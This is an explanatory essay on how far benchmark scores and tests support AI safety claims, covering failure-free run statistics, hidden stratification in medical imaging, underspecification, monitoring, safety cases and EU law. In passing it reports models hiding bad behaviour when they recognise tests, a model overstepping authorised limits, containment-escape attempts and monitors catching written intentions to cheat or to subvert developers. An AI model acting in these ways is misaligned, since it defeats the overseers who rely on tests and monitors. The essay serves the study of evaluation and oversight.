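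Some evidence also suggests that results carry over between benchmarks that measure the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared 19 models' scores on AgentHarm, which involves tasks with several steps, with their results on a separate jailbreak test, which involves written replies. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, so a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests seems fairly consistent across the two settings. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests used OpenAI models as judges. The result supports a claim about harmful compliance, which is much narrower than a claim that a model is safe.

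A failing result is often stronger evidence than a passing one. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon has shown that it can, however artificial the test, while a model that refuses might still comply if the request were worded differently. Evaluation awareness adds to this difference, because a model that recognises a test is more likely to hide bad behaviour than to fake it.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. To justify the decision, OpenAI needed only evidence that the model sometimes overstepped those limits, which is much easier to obtain than evidence that it never would.

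## What a score needs before it can support a safety claim

One failed test can justify holding a system back, but a good score supports releasing it only if several other things are true as well. A test result and the risk to users are two different averages:

$$\text{test loss}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s\big(x_i,f(x_i)\big)\qquad\qquad\text{risk}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{use}}\big[h\big(x,f(x)\big)\big]$$

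Here $f$ is the system, $x_i$ is one of the $n$ test inputs and $s$ is the penalty the score gives to the system's output. On the right, $x$ is an input from actual use and $h$ is the harm the output does. Inferring the right-hand average from the left-hand one requires five premises.

| Premise | What would make it false | Checks that test it |
|---|---|---|
| The score measures the property that matters | A harmful error barely changes the score | Blinded human review, task-based tests, planted errors |
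| The test inputs resemble those in use | Users bring inputs that the test lacks, or has in other proportions | Stress tests, separate results for each group, monitoring in use |
| The score weights errors by harm | A fatal error costs no more than a trivial one | Experts grade the severity of a sample of errors |
| The test bounds rare failures | The test is too small for a rare failure to turn up | A confidence limit from independent trials |
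| Nobody tuned the system to the score | The score improved while the property behind it did not | New test cases, and a second score that played no part in development |

All five premises have to hold, and strong evidence for one does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a language model may refuse every request in a very large test, but that is weak evidence of safety if real users phrase their requests differently. Yu and colleagues warn about the first premise in the table, noting that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

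### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

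The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. After 3,000 results with no failures, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A system with that failure rate, used a million times a day, would fail about 1,000 times a day. The limit rises to about 4.7/$n$ if the test finds one failure and 6.3/$n$ if it finds two.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If one person died, the company would need about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about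 400 years with the same fleet.

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles by February 2026 are still short of the 275 million. Even if nobody had died, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. That rate also covers motorcycles and every kind of road, so it is a rough benchmark for city taxis. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the injury rate is below the national one.

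Tests often violate the formula's assumptions. If an evaluator writes 100 prompts and rewords each one 30 times, the 3,000 results may contain little more information than 100 trials, for which the limit is 3%. After a software update, miles driven on the old version may no longer count. The limit also doesn't apply to people who search for failures on purpose, because their requests are not random draws from what the test sampled.

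### A failing group inside a good average

Suppose a system fails on 40% of inputs from a group that makes up 2% of the total, and on 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.02\times0.40+0.98\times0.001=0.00898$$

so its score is 99.1%. Out of 10,000 inputs, about 80 of the 90 failures fall on the 200 inputs in the small group. If that group consists of patients with a certain implant, the 99.1% is close to useless to them.

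A bigger test would measure the 99.1% more precisely but wouldn't reveal the group. Somebody has to label which inputs belong to it. Even with labels, showing that the group's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 inputs from the group with no failures, and a random sample would need about 15,000 inputs to include that many. Deliberately collecting extra cases from the group takes less effort.

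Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example, a network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a model ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it. The network scored 0.87 on this measure, close to the published result for such a model. But a radiologist who reviewed the missed cases noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The network scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

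About 80% of the positive test cases were patients already treated with a drain, so they dominated the average. The network did worst on patients without a drain, whom a doctor would most want it to find.

A network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist described as subtle. Those 38 were 6% of the fractures but about a third of the misses. A human reader can usually see an obvious fracture without help, so the average again overstated the system's performance on the cases where help matters.

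Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the groups in advance, but this works only for groups they think of. An auditor can look through the errors for a pattern, as with the drains, but may overlook a rare one. Software can sort the cases into clusters using the network's internal features and compare their error rates. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. In a set of upper-limb X-rays, the clusters did not separate the known groups.

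Later work has mostly confirmed the problem rather than solved it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have about each image, such as the patient's age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) therefore ignores such information and groups X-rays by how their detail is distributed between coarse and fine frequencies, which reflects properties like sharpness and sensor noise. The researchers trained networks on images from one hospital system and tested them on images from that source and three others.

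Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size with the same share of sick patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. This held for three conditions and three types of network. Images with unusual profiles often had much worse results, but for two conditions in a Spanish dataset they had better ones. An unusual profile is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not reliably predict failure. Halimi and colleagues present the method as working without labelled failures, but this applies only to forming the groups, since finding out which group does badly still takes correct diagnoses.

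### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes a test cannot distinguish a good system from a bad one, even in principle. D'Amour and colleagues describe this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many systems that score equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use.

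One of their illustrations is the start of an epidemic. Suppose that in one model each infected person infects 0.4 others per day and stays infectious for five days, so a fifth of them recover each day. In another model, the figures are 0.3 per day and ten days. Early on, infections grow at the rate of new infections minus recoveries, which is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 per day in one model and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the other. Both fit the first weeks equally well. But with $R$ as the number of people that each person infects in total, the largest share of the population infected at once is

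$$1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R}$$

$R$ is 2 in one model and 3 in the other, so their peaks are 15% and 30%. A hospital that planned for the 15% peak would have half the beds it needs if the peak were 30%.

D'Amour and colleagues then showed the same effect in neural networks. They trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies' accuracy was nearly identical on the usual test images but varied much more on corrupted versions, such as pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina showed a similar pattern when tested on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

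The CT experiment by Maier and colleagues is a more recent example, although it compared different methods rather than copies of the same one. Two methods with almost the same score on clean scans scored very differently once the team added mild noise. A hospital could not have known from the clean scores which to buy. A developer who retrains a system and gets the same score therefore cannot assume that the new version has the same weaknesses as the old one.

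### Choosing a version by its score

A developer can tune a system to a test without ever training on it. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer runs each on 1,000 independent questions and keeps the best. Chance alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{1000}}\approx0.0095$$

or about one percentage point. The best of 20 such scores is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version will appear to be about 91.8% accurate. On fresh questions it would score 90%. If all the versions face the same questions, their errors overlap and the exaggeration is smaller.

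Training directly on a score can do more damage. Ryou and colleagues, for example, retrained a super-resolution program using a score that imitated a slower one, and the program improved much more on the imitation than on the original. Language models' training data also now covers so much of the internet that it may include the test questions. Yu and colleagues recommend checking for such overlap and designing test sets that resist leaks.

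New test cases collected after development ends deal with both luck and leaked questions. They do not help if the score is a poor measure, because a system tuned to exploit the score will exploit it on new cases too.

### Human review and planted errors

The most direct check on a score is to have subject experts review the outputs. Reviewers should be blinded to which system produced each output and which result the developer hopes for. Mixing in untouched originals shows how often reviewers report errors that aren't there. Radiologists' reader studies are the most developed version of this kind of review. Reviewers can also grade how serious each error is, which almost no automatic score does.

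But reviewers cannot find errors that are not visible in what they are shown. They need to see the source next to the output, and even then the people who labelled compressed photographs often disagreed. Review is also slow, so samples are small. If a panel checks 300 transcripts and finds no invented threat, it has shown only that fewer than about 1% of transcripts contain one.

Planted errors show how much a review misses. Suppose a developer hides 100 known errors among the outputs and the reviewers find 80 of them, along with 40 errors that the system made itself. If the system's own errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, the reviewers caught 80% of those too, so the best estimate of the total is

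$$\frac{40}{80/100}=50$$

and about ten remain undiscovered. The same method works for automatic detectors.

The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones. If they are more obvious, reviewers will seem better than they are, and more than ten errors will remain. In HalluGen, for example, the detector that did best on one kind of artificial error was not the best on real outputs. Planted errors can show that a check misses a known kind of mistake, but not that it would catch a kind nobody has thought to plant.

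### Stress tests

In a stress test, the developer changes one thing about the inputs, for example by adding noise, using another hospital's scanner or rewording a question. If performance drops, the developer knows the cause. The closed-loop driving tests that start the car away from the human driver's path are stress tests.

A stress test shows that a failure is possible and roughly what triggers it, but not how often it would happen in use, which depends on how often the trigger occurs. Passing a stress test also supports only a narrow claim. Maier and colleagues conclude that no challenge based on a single factor can certify that a reconstruction method works in general, and they want benchmarks to vary many realistic factors at once.

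Safety benchmarks for language models rarely focus on problems that machine learning researchers have documented elsewhere for years, such as poorer performance on data unlike the training data. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of these benchmarks and found that only five dealt mainly with such problems.

Testers can also search for the worst case instead of choosing it in advance. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed systems in which it trains new ones. Although a successful escape proves that the system has a hole, a failed attempt is evidence only about attackers of similar strength, and the next model may be stronger.

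### Conformal risk control

Some checks come with a mathematical guarantee. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in a 2022 paper of that name, applies to a system with a setting $\lambda$ that makes it more cautious. In software that outlines tumours in scans, for example, a higher $\lambda$ could make the outline larger. The developer needs $n$ labelled cases for calibration and a loss that never rises as $\lambda$ rises, such as the share of the tumour that the outline misses. With $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ as the average loss on those cases, $B$ as the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ as the tolerated risk, the developer picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

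$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\leq\alpha$$

The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$. The argument has two steps:

1. Imagine that the developer already knew the next case and chose the least cautious setting that kept the average loss over all $n+1$ cases at or below $\alpha$. If the cases come from the same source in random order, the next one is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$.
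2. In reality the developer does not know the next case, so the formula assumes that its loss is $B$, the worst possible. That leads to a setting at least as cautious as the imagined one, and more caution never raises the loss.

With 999 calibration cases, a maximum loss of 1 and a tolerated risk of 5%, the average calibration loss must be at most 4.9%. The method makes no assumption about how the network works, which is a strength because nobody can prove much about the network.

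However, the guarantee is an average. An expected loss of 5% could mean that the system misses 5% of every tumour, misses one tumour in 20 completely, or misses every tumour in a group that makes up 2% of patients while averaging a loss of about 3% for everyone else. A developer can calibrate separately for each group, but only if somebody has identified the group and there are enough cases from it. The guarantee also averages over the possible sets of calibration cases, so an unlucky set can leave a system above the limit. And it no longer holds when the inputs change, for instance because the hospital buys a new scanner. Conformal risk control turns a score into a usable setting, but it relies on the test inputs resembling those in use and on the loss reflecting harm.

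### Monitoring in use

Only monitoring during use covers the inputs a system actually receives. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that monitoring during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks found new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. OpenAI says that by November it was monitoring its most advanced models in most settings inside and outside the company, including all internal uses with tools.

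The account is good evidence that passing the earlier tests was not enough. It also comes from the developer, which chose what to publish.

Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a misspelt name but much less so for a fatal dose. It also finds only the failures that the monitor can detect. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat than when it doesn't. In a hospital, nobody may ever learn that an accelerated scan failed to show a lesion. Few reported incidents can mean that the system is safe or that the monitor is weak. One way to tell which is to plant known failures and see how many the monitor detects.

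### Safety cases

No single check covers all five premises, so someone has to combine the evidence. Engineers in several industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

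A safety case starts with one main claim and breaks it down into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For MRI software, the main claim might be that radiologists miss no more knee injuries on fourfold-accelerated scans than on complete ones. That could rest on four smaller claims:

- Radiologists find the same injuries on both kinds of scan, according to a reader study.
- The software rarely adds or removes structures, according to a blinded review with planted errors.
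- The hospital's scanners and patients resemble those in the tests.
- Staff would notice and report a failure, and somebody would act on the report.

An SSIM score would support at most a minor claim in this argument, perhaps that a small update had not made the images worse. Writing the argument out shows what is missing and where claims depend on one another. For example, two safeguards that each miss 10% of failures together miss 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they miss the same failures.

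*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed arguing that the most advanced current AI models cannot cause a catastrophe because tests show that they lack the necessary abilities. This argument relies on low scores, so it needs evidence that the models performed as well as they could. For more capable systems, developers would have to argue that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, which are harder claims to test.

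### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, after several incidents with its own agents, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new behaviour.

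Test scores play a limited part in OpenAI's proposal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block further work. Much of the proposal concerns other evidence and controls, such as reviews of the training data, attempts to break the containment, records that an agent cannot alter and live monitoring. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and that any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

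The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: training did not reward models for subverting their developers, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A benchmark score would bear mainly on the claim about tests. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi objects that these terms fall short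 of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

### Criticism of safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In their view, AI safety cases mostly argue at the end of development that a system is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also rely on decisions made throughout design, and test flights are only one part of their evidence. Feakins and colleagues also found a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test evidence, with no argument to connect the two. That argument would have to include the five premises.

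They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document written only to approve a decision already made. Among the other critics they discuss, Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases make developers reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a company needs only one convincing argument, after which it can stop testing. Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading, since a proper safety case stays in force and changes until the system goes out of use. But the temptation to stop testing is real, because the company that writes the case usually wants to release the product.

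OpenAI proposes asking for the documents during training instead of just before release, which answers part of this criticism. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the list as far better than current practice but does not think completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that the list covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. Planted errors and stress tests have the same limit, and laying out the argument better doesn't remove it.

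### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require some developers to publish their scores. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and many that serve as medical devices, but a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it answers questions.

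The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it in July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Article 15 sets no minimum score and does not choose the metrics. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so much will depend on technical standards. The robustness requirement goes beyond average performance, because it covers errors and faults that arise in use. But the duty to declare accuracy does not by itself require a developer to break the figure down. Article 13 separately requires the instructions to give the system's performance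 for specific groups of people "when appropriate". This would seem appropriate for a system that scores 99.1% overall but fails 40% of the time for one group, if the developer has identified that group.
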